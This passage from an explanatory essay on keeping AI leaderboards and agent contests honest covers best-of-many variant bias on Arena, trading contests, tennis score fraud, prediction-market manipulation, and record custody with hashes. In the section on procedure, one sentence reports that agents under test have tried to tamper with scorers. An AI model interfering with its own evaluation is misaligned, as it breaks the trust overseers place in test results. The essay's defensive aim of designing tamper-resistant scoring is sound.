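Three weeks after the Maverick episode, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) criticized Arena much more broadly. It combined records of 2 million battles, Arena's term for votes between two anonymous answers, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. The researchers also collected battles from the site between January and March 2025 to count unreleased models that companies were testing under code names.

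Meta had 27 such variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4, and Google had 10. Meta had another 16 on the image-understanding leaderboard, for a total of 43. The researchers found no private variants from academic labs. A company could compare its private scores and release only the best variant, leaving the other scores unpublished. Private testing was common by then. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models.

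Battles also give companies data, because each one sends a real user's request to two models, and a company that serves its own model can keep the requests it receives. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. Private variants explain part of this gap, because each one brings in more requests. Arena also showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, the most-shown models from Google and OpenAI took part in 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for Reka's, a small startup. Arena had retired 205 of the 243 models without notice, although its official list named only 47.

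To test whether Arena data helps, the researchers trained a model on mixtures with different shares of it. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena requests, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%.

The paper discloses its own conflict of interest. Eight of its thirteen authors worked at Cohere, a company that enters models on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that Arena seemed to show one of Cohere's models less often than rival models. Some of their recommendations, such as fairer sampling, would help Cohere. This conflict is a reason to check their numbers, and Arena did so publicly.

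### Arena's reply

Arena did not dispute the count of 27 variants, but it denied that private testing was an unstated policy, noting that it had published the rules on March 1, 2024. Those rules, from LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the leaderboard, let a company test an unreleased model anonymously, see the result privately and withdraw the model. The practice was therefore not secret, but Arena also promised that a future policy would explicitly allow several variants per company. This suggests that the old rules left the point unclear, and unclear rules give an advantage to companies that think to ask about them.

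Arena also denied favouring big laboratories. It wrote that any company may submit as many variants as it likes, as long as Arena has capacity, and that Arena had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. This is a good answer to the claim that Arena shut Cohere out, although some of the nine were part of the researchers' own experiment. But it doesn't explain how Arena decides who gets a place when capacity runs short, and the companies affected by that decision are now Arena's customers.

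On data, Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and gave 40.9% instead, because the lower number leaves out open-weight models such as Llama. The paper counts those separately. Its figures of 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's total, so the two sides roughly agree on who received the data. Arena added that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve users' experience. That is a reasonable business decision, but it also gives the leading companies more training data.

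Arena's objection to the training experiment is stronger. ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so a higher win rate there doesn't show how much a model would gain from live human votes. Singh and colleagues report a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Arena rankings, but that correlation holds for models in general, and a model trained specifically on Arena data could be an exception.

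The remaining disagreement was about how much a company gains by picking its best variant. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in their summary, but about 50 points from 20 in the body of the paper. Arena put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and said it would shrink to zero as new votes arrived.

### What the best of many attempts gains by luck

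A short calculation shows where these numbers come from. On a standard rating scale of this kind, a model rated d points above its opponent wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Near even odds, one rating point changes the chance of winning by ln(10)/1600, or about 0.144 percentage points. After 1,000 votes, the measured win rate has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1000), or about 1.58 percentage points. Dividing 1.58 by 0.144 gives a standard error of about 11 rating points. This estimate assumes the opponents' ratings are known and ignores ties.

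If a company tests 27 equally good variants, their measured ratings will still differ by luck. If the company keeps the variant with the highest rating, and the ratings are normally distributed, that rating will on average be about 2 standard errors, or 22 points, too high. Votes that arrive after the choice don't have this bias. Pooling 2,000 new votes with the original 1,000 cuts the bias to a third, or about 7 points, and using only the new votes removes it.

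| Equal variants tested | Expected bias after 1,000 votes each | After pooling 2,000 fresh votes | Using only the fresh votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | 17 | 6 | 0 |
| 27 | 22 | 7 | 0 |
| 50 | 25 | 8 | 0 |

The first few extra attempts cause most of the bias. Singh and colleagues suggest a limit of, for example, three variants at a time, but even three would leave a bias of 9 points. A company could also test three, withdraw them and test three more. The limit therefore needs to cover the total number of attempts, and it works best with fresh data.

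A bias of 22 points is small, equivalent to winning about 53% of votes against an equal opponent, but it can still matter in a crowded ranking. Singh and colleagues entered two copies of the same Cohere model without telling Arena they were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the difference was noise because the margins of error overlapped. Arena was right, but a company allowed to keep the higher of two scores still benefits from that noise.

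Arena's estimate is about right for the case it chose. With 3,000 votes, the standard error falls to about 6 points, and by this method the best of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points too high, compared with Arena's estimate of 11. But if the minimum is 1,000 votes, the company can choose much earlier, and the bias from 50 variants is then about 25 points.

Variants usually differ in their true ratings. Suppose those ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, with the same measurement error of 11. The measured ratings then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 11²), or about 23, so the best of 27 variants scores about 46 points above the average. About 35 of those points are real and 11 are luck. The company gains more than it would from equal variants, but less of that gain is luck. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, criticizes the paper's simulation for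 mixing real gains with luck and argues that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's job.

This is a fair point, and it also explains the large disagreement over numbers, because the simulated gain depends mainly on how much the variants differ. But a preference among Arena's voters may not carry over to other uses, as the experimental Maverick showed. A rival that can test only one variant also misses the 35 real points. Fresh votes won't give it the same chance to choose among variants, but equal access to testing would.

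In the invented contest, an agent's best of 27 runs would beat its average by about 10 tasks, which is the winner's entire lead. No later votes would reduce the effect of that luck, so the company would have to rerun the chosen agent on new tasks.

### What Arena's policy now permits

Arena's policy of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still permits private testing. Companies may enter as many model variants as Arena has capacity to test, under anonymous labels, and may withdraw one before its rating settles. A rating needs at least 1,000 votes. Arena gives the result only to the company and shares conversations from the test to help improve the model.

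The rules are stricter for public models. Neither the company nor Arena can pause or stop a test once it has begun, and Arena publishes the score at the end. The leaderboard includes only models that the public can use. A company may launch a model on Arena first if it publicly promises general access within two weeks and confirms in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the released version differs from the tested one, or if the company withdraws access within 30 days. These rules would keep a model like the experimental Maverick off the leaderboard unless Meta released that version too. Arena's newer text, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, adds that access must be worldwide. It no longer mentions letting a company choose the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) for a public test.

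Arena labels a score "preliminary" if it includes votes from before the model's release, and keeps the label until enough fresh votes arrive. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* dates this label to September 18, 2025. In its reply to the paper, Arena had proposed waiting for 2,000 fresh votes, and only when a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The later policy covers every anonymous test but doesn't define "enough". It also doesn't specify whether the old votes stay in the score. Adding fresh votes reduces the bias, but removing it requires dropping the old ones. Arena can do this. In July 2026, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onward, without giving a reason in the changelog.

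Arena has adopted Singh and colleagues' proposal for a public list of retired models, but not their main proposals, which are a fixed cap on private variants and a ban on withdrawing scores. Readers still can't find out from the policy whether the maker of a first-place model tested one variant or thirty.

### Choosing when to stop

An organizer that can choose when a contest ends has an advantage similar to that of a company that can choose its best variant. Suppose two equally good agents in the invented contest work through the 500 tasks in random order, and the hosting company may stop after any batch of 100. Ignoring ties, its customer has a 50% chance of leading after all 500 tasks, but about a 75% chance of leading at one or more of the five possible stopping points. The company could stop when its customer is ahead and report the score truthfully.

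Alpha Arena, a contest in which AI models traded cryptocurrency with real money, shows how much a contest's results can depend on the date they are measured. It is unrelated to the Arena leaderboard. Its organizer, the research company Nof1, gave six models $10,000 each on October 18, 2025, and let them trade for about 17 days. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports that Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek had doubled their money by October 27. A week later the market had turned. Qwen finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489, while Claude, Gemini, Grok and GPT-5 had each lost thousands of dollars, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

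Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained*, written while DeepSeek was leading, gives the contest's end date as November 3 at 5 p.m. Eastern time. Because that date was already public, Nof1 was not free to stop on October 27, when it could have announced that two AI models had doubled their money in nine days. Nof1 had a reason to want such a result, since its founder, Jay Azhang, hoped to build his own trading model.

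Even the mid-contest result was weak evidence of skill. Ross (2025), in *Zero alpha*, simulated a trader that bought and sold the same assets at random, with similar borrowing and a similar number of trades. It did as well as the model then in the lead in about 10% of cases. That figure still overstates the evidence for the leader's skill, because the leader was the best of Alpha Arena's six models. If six independent random traders each had a 10% chance of doing that well, at least one would succeed about 47% of the time (1 − 0.9⁶). The real models traded in the same market and were not independent, so 47% is only a rough guide. Ross concluded that none of the final results looked better than random trading.

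Later contests did not settle the matter. In a round on technology stocks, only Grok 4.2 made a profit, according to 80eight's *AI trading engines keep up their losing streak* (2026). In HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026), ten models each traded $100,000 for six weeks, mainly in currencies. Qwen made 9.9%, and DeepSeek, second in Alpha Arena, came last, losing 15.1%. These were newer models in a different market, so the test can't show that the earlier ranking was wrong. The school also warns against treating six weeks of results as a measure of long-term ability.

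A fixed date prevents an organizer from picking a flattering moment, but it doesn't make a short contest informative. Claude made only 38 trades in Alpha Arena, and all six models faced the same few market swings. After the first season, Nof1 planned to test several prompts and several variations of each model. This would provide more evidence about each model if Nof1 published the results of every variation. Publishing only the best would repeat the problem of the 27 variants.

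### Writing the rules

An organizer should publish its rules before the first scored run, in enough detail that two people applying them would reach the same result. The hosting company in the invented contest could use wording like this.

| Subject | Rule for the invented contest |
|---|---|
| Frozen entries | Each entrant submits a fixed version of its agent by May 1 and confirms in writing that customers can use the same version. |
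| Attempts | Each entrant gets one scored run per task. Companies under common ownership count as one entrant. The host repeats a run once if its own machines fail. A timeout counts as a failure. |
| Publication | The host publishes the score of every entry, including entries withdrawn after scoring begins, with the settings used. |
| Stopping date | Scoring ends at noon UTC on June 30. Tasks that an agent has not finished by then count as failures. |
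| Ties | Entrants within 14 tasks of the leader share first place. |
| Changes | A public log gives the date, reason and effect of each change, and the host reports results under both the old rule and the new one. |

Under the rule on attempts, staff no longer make decisions about crashes and timeouts. Companies will resist the publication rule most, because they have good reasons to test a product privately before launch. An organizer can offer them separate practice tasks and keep those scores private. It can also delay publication until the model's release, as long as it eventually reports how many variants the company tried and what each one scored. A company that abandons a model may never want its scores published, so the rule needs a publication deadline that applies even if the model is never released.

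The margin is 14 tasks because two equally good agents would finish further apart than that by chance only about 4% of the time. Under this rule, the ten-task lead would produce joint winners, which would be less useful at a product launch but would describe the evidence better. The company has to set the margin before it knows who is close to the top, since widening or narrowing it afterwards would favour someone.

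The rules also need to specify how to determine the final score. Reports of Alpha Arena's closing balances disagree. ForkLog's figures put Gemini fourth and Grok fifth, while the losses listed by Protos reverse that order. It isn't clear why, though rankings in a trading contest can depend on the minute when balances are read and how unsold assets are priced. For bets on the next season, the terms in Struct's *Will xAI's Grok 4 win the Alpha Arena Season 1.5 competition* named in advance the web page that would decide the outcome and provided for a tie-break.

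### Changing a rule after results are out

Some changes are unavoidable, because nobody can foresee every fault in a scorer. Arena's changelog has two examples from its leaderboard for AI agents. The Steerability score used to measure whether an agent fixed a mistake after a user's correction, so an agent that made no mistakes earned no credit. On September 30, 2026, Arena began to count every turn it could judge, explaining that the old score had hidden the newest leading models' advantage of needing fewer corrections. On October 12, it replaced its simple rules for scoring command-line errors with an AI judge and began measuring failures per command, and many models changed position.

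Both changes look like improvements, but Arena made them when it could already see which kinds of model would benefit, and some of the leading models come from its customers. An outsider can't tell from a good explanation whether Arena would have made the same changes if they had hurt those customers. The log at least shows when and why the scoring changed, and Arena promised to publish recalculated scores. Publishing the old and new rankings side by side would show which models moved. An organizer could also apply a new rule only from the next round, which is slower but gives it less opportunity to choose a result.

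That option does not suit a real bug, which may have denied an entrant points it had earned. The organizer should correct such a bug for everyone. If the bug is in the scorer, re-scoring the stored outputs is enough. If it is in the harness, it may have changed how the agents behaved, so the organizer has to re-run them. In the invented contest, this could mean another 20,000 runs.

### A sealed exam for AI models

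Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, propose a contest that combines many of these rules and is modelled on the international school olympiads. Entrants would know the rules, time limits and scoring method in advance, but not the problems or the types of problem. They would submit a fixed model before anyone outside a small committee saw the problems. The organizers would run every entry in the same harness, publish the results, and release the problems and code for others to check.

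For a first trial, Cruz and Aji suggest 5 to 10 tasks with 100 to 500 questions each. People who write tasks could not enter models in the same round. Before scoring, the organizers would publish a digital fingerprint of the locked task file so that outsiders could later detect any change. The harness would allow a second attempt only after a temporary technical failure. If an agent's answers vary by chance, the rules would fix the number of runs and the method of combining them. The organizers would rerun every entry after any bug fix.

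Cruz and Aji acknowledge that teams could still try many variants privately and submit the best. But teams would have to choose using other tests, and the luck that made a variant look best on those tests would not carry over to unseen problems, for the same reason that fresh votes remove the bias on Arena. Sealed tasks also make it harder to train for the test itself. As evidence that this matters, Cruz and Aji cite an experiment in which researchers wrote new problems to match a well-known set of school mathematics questions. Accuracy on the new problems was up to 13% lower for models in some families.

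The exam would be slow and expensive to organize. The suggested schedule allows four to six weeks for collecting tasks, four for selecting and sealing them, four to six for entries and one or two for scoring, so results would arrive 13 to 18 weeks after the first call. Published tasks cannot be reused in another sealed round, so the organizers have to persuade experts to write new ones each time. Cruz and Aji also want separate groups to set the rules, choose the tasks, run the models and write the report. A small contest may not have enough qualified people without a stake in an entrant.

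Central scoring also makes the harness more important, because a bad setting would affect every entry. With only a few tasks, the committee's choice of subjects could decide the winner. Many leading models run only on their makers' computers. The organizers could ask a company to promise not to change its model during the exam, but they could not check whether it kept that promise or whether the model used hidden tools. Cruz and Aji would therefore report results for these models separately from those for models the organizers run themselves.

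Nobody has run the exam yet, so its benefits are predictions. Its surprise task types suit a general test of language models better than a contest for a particular job. Customers of the invented contest want to know how well agents repair software, so they would learn little from an unexpected translation task. The hosting company could announce the subject but keep the 500 repair tasks sealed, which would preserve most of the protection against picking a lucky variant.

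## Deciding who records and holds the scoring data

Sealed tasks and fixed rules protect a contest only if the records of what each agent did are accurate and nobody alters them later. In the invented contest, the hosting company makes and stores these records. Professional tennis had a similar problem in thousands of small matches, where one umpire made the only record that bookmakers used.

### Selling the score feed in tennis

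At small professional tournaments, the chair umpire enters each point on a handheld device, which sends the score straight to the betting markets. In 2011, the International Tennis Federation (ITF), which runs the lowest level of the professional game, agreed to sell this feed to Sportradar, a Swiss data company. *Independent Review of Integrity in Tennis* (Lewis, Wilkinson and Henzelin, 2018), written for the sport's governing bodies, studied the effects. In 2013, bookmakers could offer bets on 40,000 matches at events with prize money of $15,000 or $25,000, and by 2016 on more than 60,000. Over the same period, alerts about possible corruption at that level rose from 15 to 240 a year.

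The contract's extension for 2017 to 2021 was worth about $70 million to the ITF, or $14 million a year. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tennis match-fixing probe targets growing market for sports data* (2018) puts this at six times the original price. The ITF told the reviewers that the extra money went mainly into prize money, development and integrity measures. The ITF had a reason to sell data from as many matches as possible, including those with few spectators and players who could barely cover their costs. It had no reason to favour a player, because it earned the same whoever won.

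The ITF argued that betting companies would otherwise have sent their own scouts, and that an official feed gave the sport some control. This was partly true, since Sportradar had already covered more than 7,000 ITF matches in 2011. Lewis and colleagues accepted that some betting existed before the sale, but found little evidence that it was widespread at the lowest level. They concluded that the ITF had not properly assessed the risk. The ITF replied that it had consulted the sport's integrity unit, but the unit's head at the time did not remember any formal discussion, and nobody had kept a record of the advice.

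The reviewers recommended ending the sale of live scores from $15,000 events. In their interim report, they had also wanted to end it at $25,000 events, but the ITF and Sportradar objected that bookmakers would turn to unofficial data. For matches whose data remained on sale, the reviewers wanted a live stream, a trained umpire, an event supervisor and a video showing the electronic scoreboard, so that an investigator could compare the score with the play.

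In December 2019, the ITF and the sport's new supervisory board agreed to phase out live scoring data at all $15,000 events. *ITF stops live scoring at 15K events, part of anti-corruption measures* (2019) lists video recording and access control among the other steps. The ITF continued to sell data from other events. Infront, which buys the data, supplies the ITF with more than 650 scoring devices for umpires under a five-year deal that began in 2025. The ITF has since extended the partnership, which includes data capture by computer vision and covers over 66,000 matches a year, though it is unclear from that total how many are at $15,000 events.

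Infront buys the scoring data, and its devices are used to record it. This belongs in an interest table, though it is not evidence of misuse. Cameras could reduce the risk by creating a record that the umpire does not enter, especially if someone other than Infront kept a copy.

### How a second record exposed false scores

An umpire can help a bettor by entering a score late. In 2016, Paul Newman of The Independent reported allegations that some umpires had delayed updates by up to 60 seconds. During that time, a bettor who knew who had won the point could bet against a bookmaker who did not. The International Tennis Integrity Agency's *Belarussian tennis umpire Alexey Izotov suspended three years* describes an offer of payment for such delays in Minsk in November 2019. Izotov failed to report the offer and tried to involve other officials in manipulating scores.

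Three umpires in Tunisia went further and entered points that did not match the play. ITIA's *Three Tunisian umpires banned* reports bans of 20 years for Majd Affi and seven years each for Mohamed Ghassen Snene and Abderahim Gharsallah. *Decision on Liability and Sanction* (Mulcahy, 2022), the hearing officer's ruling, explains how investigators caught them. From about the end of 2018, the scoring devices automatically recorded sound, so an investigator could compare the score the umpire called with the score he entered.

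In one match in October 2020, Affi called the end of a game but then entered three more points that apparently never took place. The device recorded each as lasting one second. A bet on the score he entered would have won. He had also selected another umpire's name on the device, when bookmakers had stopped offering bets on his own matches. Mulcahy found this charge proven.

Mulcahy rejected an earlier charge from 2016, when there was no sound recording. A bettor in Tunisia had correctly predicted that each of ten games in two of Affi's matches would last exactly six points, at combined odds of about 82,000 to 1, and some of the recorded timings looked odd. She decided that unusual bets and timings were not enough. She also rejected a 2020 charge in which the bets looked suspicious but the sound matched the entered score.

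The same device made both records, so they were not fully independent, but they were useful because the umpire typed only one of them. An agent contest likewise needs at least one record that is not written by a person or program with a stake in the score.

The problem is worse when there is only one record of an event and nobody else saw it. In August 2014, bookmakers took bets on a friendly football match between Freamunde of Portugal and Ponferradina of Spain, but the clubs never played it. People in the betting industry call this a ghost match. Bookmakers often rely on a scout who reports from the ground, and without another source they can't tell an invented match from a real one.

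An organizer could invent an agent's run by writing a plausible transcript and score. This is harder when someone else also keeps records. The company that serves the agent's model can count requests, and the owner of the machines can log when they were busy. If the organizer claimed a six-hour run but the company had no record of matching requests, the organizer would have to explain why.

### When an outside source decides the result

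Prediction markets let people bet on future events, and many settle bets using an outside source. In November 2025, users of one such market, Polymarket, were betting on whether Russian forces would take the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad by November 15. The bet was settled using an online map by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. On the night of the deadline, someone changed the map to show a Russian advance at the location named in the contract, and the people who had bet on a capture won. The institute removed the change before the next day's work began and called it unauthorized. The timing is suspicious, but it does not show who made the edit or whether that person had placed a bet.

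The institute drew its map to inform people about the war, but Polymarket's use of it gave outsiders a financial reason to want it changed. An agent contest can create the same problem by scoring forecasts or web research against a public page. Its organizer should save a copy of the page at a stated time and wait before using it. Waiting delays the result, but a rule that counted a change only after it had stayed on the map for two days would have ignored this one.

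Even an accurate source can give a manipulated result if somebody can change the thing it measures. Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts pay $1 if the price of Bitcoin rises over five minutes and nothing if it falls. Until August 2026, the outcome depended on a single reading of the price at the end. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found signs that some traders who held these contracts bought or sold Bitcoin in the last seconds to push the price their way. The study covered about 16,000 contracts over two months, according to Heid (2026) in *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design*.

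After Polymarket launched the contract in February 2026, the net flow of orders in the last ten seconds rose by about 50% on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. Part of the price movement then reversed within ten seconds. Dai and colleagues classified the tenth of contracts with the largest late order flow as manipulated. In those contracts, when the late flow ran against a side that had seemed 90–100% likely to win, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal contracts.

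Those two percentages alone don't prove manipulation. Large orders move prices whatever the buyer's motive, so choosing contracts with large late orders would produce more upsets. The reversals are better evidence, because a price change caused by real news should last. Dai and colleagues also considered whether traders were protecting themselves against losses on the contracts, but argued that there was almost nothing to protect when one side was nearly certain to win, and that a careful trader would have built the position earlier.

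The strongest evidence came when Polymarket changed the rule. From August 14, it used the average price over the last 60 seconds, so a push confined to the last ten seconds had a sixth as much effect. The signs of manipulation then largely disappeared, and late pushes against the favoured side succeeded no more often than in normal contracts.

Dai and colleagues also identified 821 likely manipulators, who made $8.2 million in the contracts classified as manipulated. Using the same method on the 79 days before the change, the researchers found 921 accounts with $7.4 million in profits. Those accounts made only $8,000 in the next 79 days. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the new rule, because the researchers chose the accounts for their earlier profits, some of which were probably luck. The drop in successful pushes doesn't depend on how they chose the accounts.

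In this case, the result could be manipulated even if the price feed and the trading records were both correct. A trading contest for agents should therefore value each account using an average of several prices. A contest that measures a website's speed or a program's running time should take several readings at times the entrants can't predict.

### A procedure for an agent contest

These cases suggest a procedure the hosting company could follow. First, the harness should record each step in the transcript as the agent takes it, using storage that the agent can't change. The record should include exact times and the versions of the task, agent, harness and scorer. The harness should also fill in the entrant's identity automatically, since a person selecting it from a menu can select the wrong one, as Affi did.

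The next step is to keep two copies of the scoring data under separate control. As each run ends, the harness sends one copy to the company and another to an outside custodian, such as a university department with no stake in an entrant. Keeping both copies on the company's system would protect against disk failure, but the same employee could alter both. If the company sent the outside copy only after the contest, it would have time to change the data first.

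The outside custodian doesn't need to read the tasks. The harness can encrypt the custodian's copy before sending it, and a third party, such as a lawyer, can hold the key. The company must not hold the only key, because it could then refuse to open the records in a dispute. Storage is cheap. If each run takes 5 megabytes, all 20,000 runs need 100 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

Someone also has to compare the copies. If the company changes ten of the runner-up's verdicts after the second copy is sent, a random check of 200 of the 20,000 runs has only about a 10% chance of including any of the ten. A program can compare all the verdicts in seconds and would find every change. It would miss verdicts that were already wrong when the harness copied them, so a verifier would still need to re-score the outputs.

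The scorer should run on a separate system from the agent. When a run ends, the harness should stop the agent, copy its output to the scorer and return nothing to the agent's machine. The answer key should never be on that machine. Agents being tested have tried to tamper with scorers, so the organizer should guard against interference from agents as well as people.

Organizers will still need to make corrections, for example when a task has a wrong answer key. Each correction should add a line to a log with the old value, the new value, the time, the reason and the person responsible. Nobody should be able to overwrite earlier lines. An entrant that loses credit for ten tasks through corrections can then see which ten and ask about them.

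| Part of the record | Who makes it | Who keeps the second copy |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript and final output | Harness | Outside custodian |
| Count of requests to the model | Company that serves the model | Outside custodian |
| Verdict on each run | Scorer | Outside custodian, with totals sent to entrants |
| Corrections | Person who makes the correction | Outside custodian, with daily notice to entrants |
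| Outside web page or price | Harness, at a stated time | Outside custodian, from its own reading |

Finally, the rules should state how long the custodian will keep the records. Mulcahy heard charges in May 2022 about matches from November 2016, five and a half years earlier. Few software contests will need to keep records that long. Three years would be a reasonable minimum for the hosting company, extended while a dispute is open or anyone still advertises the result. A deletion date also helps entrants, since transcripts may reveal how their agents work.

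### Sealing a record with a hash

If the two copies differ, a verifier knows that something is wrong but not which copy is correct. A hash, which is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file, can help identify the correct one. The same file always gives the same hash. With a common method called SHA-256, the 64-character hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

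At the end of each day, the hosting company can hash every new transcript, output and verdict, hash the list of those hashes, and email the final hash to all 40 entrants. This is called a hash commitment. If the company later changes any of the files, the recalculated hash will no longer match the emailed one. Posting the hash only on the company's own website would be weaker, because the company could replace it.

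If someone disputes a run a year later, the company gives the verifier the transcript and that day's list. The verifier hashes the transcript and looks for the result in the list, then hashes the list and compares the result with the hash in an entrant's old email. If both match, the transcript is the one the company had that day. The other transcripts stay private. The company has to keep the exact file, because even an extra space would change the hash.

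Commit-reveal uses the same idea to make a judgment final before the judge learns something that might influence it. For example, a human scorer might have to decide whether an agent passed a task without knowing which company entered the agent.

1. The scorer writes down the verdict, "pass", and adds a long random number called a salt.
2. The scorer calculates the hash of the two together and sends only the hash to the entrants.
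3. The organizer reveals which company entered the agent.
4. The scorer publishes the verdict and the salt.
5. Anyone can calculate the hash again and check that it matches.

The salt is necessary because there are only two possible verdicts. Without it, an entrant could hash "pass" and "fail" and see which result matched the hash the scorer had sent.

Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, built a system of this kind for AI models that score other models' answers. They asked seven models to score answers from three models, with and without the name of the model that wrote them. Some scores changed when the judges saw the name, but the evidence of bias is weak. In the main table for subjective questions, two of 18 pairings of judge and author reached the usual 5% significance threshold, and about one would do so by chance. Hiding the names is still an easy precaution.

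A hash can't show that a record was true when it was made. Affi could have sealed his three invented points a second after entering them, and the hash would have matched at his hearing. A hash also can't show that the judge didn't know the entrant's name, since someone could have told the judge privately. And it can't show that the record is complete, because an organizer could run an agent five times, commit to each result and later open only the best one. The rules should therefore fix the number of commitments in advance and require the organizer to open all of them, at least to a verifier.

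### Deep Blue's logs

The 1997 chess match between IBM's computer Deep Blue and Garry Kasparov shows why it matters when records are released. Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the world champion, by 3½ to 2½ in New York that May. After losing the second game, Kasparov suspected that a person had helped the machine and asked for the printed logs of its calculations. IBM refused to provide them during the match and published logs on its website later.

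IBM built Deep Blue, put up the prize money, organized the match against Kasparov and held the logs. It had good reason to keep the logs private for a few days, since they could have helped Kasparov prepare for the remaining games. But because IBM published them later, his supporters could suspect that someone had edited them. There is no evidence that anyone did, or that a person chose any of Deep Blue's moves.

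IBM could have given the arbiter a sealed copy or a hash of each log as soon as the game ended. This would have protected its secrets and ruled out later editing, but the log could still have been falsified during the game. To check, an expert would have had to rerun Deep Blue on the disputed positions, and IBM retired the machine after the match.

### A contest checked against ten requirements

The CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench challenge tested AI agents on industrial maintenance tasks, such as finding faults in cooling equipment. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) report in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* that 149 teams registered and 11 received a final rank. Patel and some co-authors work at IBM and organized the challenge. After it ended, they compared it with a ten-point checklist for trustworthy agent tests that another group had just published.

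They judged that the challenge met six points. For example, the agent and the scorer ran in separate containers (isolated software environments), and entrants could not see the answers. It partly met two more. The organizers had not tested whether an entrant could manipulate the AI judge or documented whether parts of the file system were read-only. The two remaining points were both about the robustness of the scoring.

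One part of the score was supposed to count for 10%, but it ran from 0 to 1 while the other parts ran from 0 to 100. It could add at most about 0.05 points in each half of the contest, and the winning team finished 0.227 points ahead. Putting all the parts on the same scale would have swapped first and second place, and also third and fourth.

Separate containers and secret answers could not prevent this, because the scorer used a faulty formula, and even perfect storage would have preserved the mistake. Patel and colleagues suggest auditing the scorer before a contest. One simple test would be to give it made-up results with a known correct total, such as full marks on every part.

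More than half of the teams registered for the challenge listed several user accounts, and four of the 11 ranked teams used different accounts for the two halves, so the organizers also had to match accounts to teams by hand. Multiple accounts make a limit on attempts harder to enforce, though they are not a sign of cheating. Patel and colleagues recommend shared team accounts, or publishing which member made each submission.

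The organizers deserve credit for publishing an error that affected their own result. But they did the checking themselves, with an outside checklist, so calling it an independent validation of most of their infrastructure is too strong. They also released the task scenarios and scoring records, which let outsiders look for mistakes the organizers had missed.

### Whether publishing the data is enough

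A separate custodian may seem unnecessary if everyone can see the data. Pardasani and Singh write that their public record "reduces the need for third party verifiers". In *TRUST*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026) go further and propose "tamper-proof leaderboards" without a central authority. Several reviewers would vote by commit-reveal and stand to lose money for bad judgments. A blockchain, a ledger shared across many computers, would record the decisions.

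Publishing the data helps because outsiders can then examine it. Dai and colleagues could study the Bitcoin contracts because Polymarket's trades are on a public blockchain, and Alpha Arena's public trade records gave outsiders a similar opportunity. Many people can keep copies of public data, so a later change is easy to notice. An organizer that publishes everything also can't give some researchers more access than others.

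But the public records did not prevent the manipulation on Polymarket. The contract launched in February, Dai and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on June 30, and Polymarket changed the rule in August. For about six months, people could lose money even though the evidence was public. The records were accurate, so an outside custodian would not have stopped the manipulation either, and the remedy was better settlement rules.

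Publication also does not reveal changes made before the data is released. If the hosting company publishes 19,990 honest verdicts and ten altered ones, every reader's copy will contain the same alterations. To detect them, readers need a record from before the change, such as an earlier hash or a custodian's copy. A blockchain has the same limitation, because it can show that nobody has changed an entry but not that the entry was correct. Huang and colleagues report 72.4% accuracy for their system, so more than a quarter of its judgments in those tests were wrong, and a permanent record would preserve those errors.

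In contests with hidden tasks, publishing the transcripts would reveal the tasks. Huang and colleagues plan to store material outside the blockchain and control who can see it. This still requires a custodian, or several parties sharing that role, to keep the files and enforce the access rules.

A separate custodian adds little when the organizer can publish the complete record as events happen. In a chess contest between AI models, anyone can save the moves during the game and check the result. But Deep Blue's moves were public too, and checking whether the computer had chosen them without human help still required the logs.

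The hosting company could publish the table of 20,000 verdicts, the daily hashes and a version of the correction log that doesn't reveal the tasks, so that anyone could add up the scores and see what had changed. It could deposit the tasks, answer keys, transcripts and outputs with the outside custodian. If the runner-up disputed the ten-task lead, a verifier could get those files without the company's permission.

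## How betting-integrity monitoring works and how a contest can use it

Nobody can read all 20,000 stored transcripts in the hypothetical contest, so its organizer needs signals that show which ones to read. In sport, many such signals come from bookmakers, who lose money when someone fixes a match and can see unusual bets as customers place them.

An alert is a recorded signal that an outcome or a pattern of activity needs investigation. It does not establish that anyone cheated.

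### One alert from start to finish

Suppose a bookmaker's model gives a football team a 60% chance of losing a match. With no profit margin for the bookmaker, a $1 bet on that defeat would pay back 1/0.6, or $1.67. In the hour before kick-off, customers bet so heavily on a defeat that the payout falls to $1.25, which implies an 80% chance. This could be because the team's goalkeeper is injured, or because some customers know that the players intend to lose.

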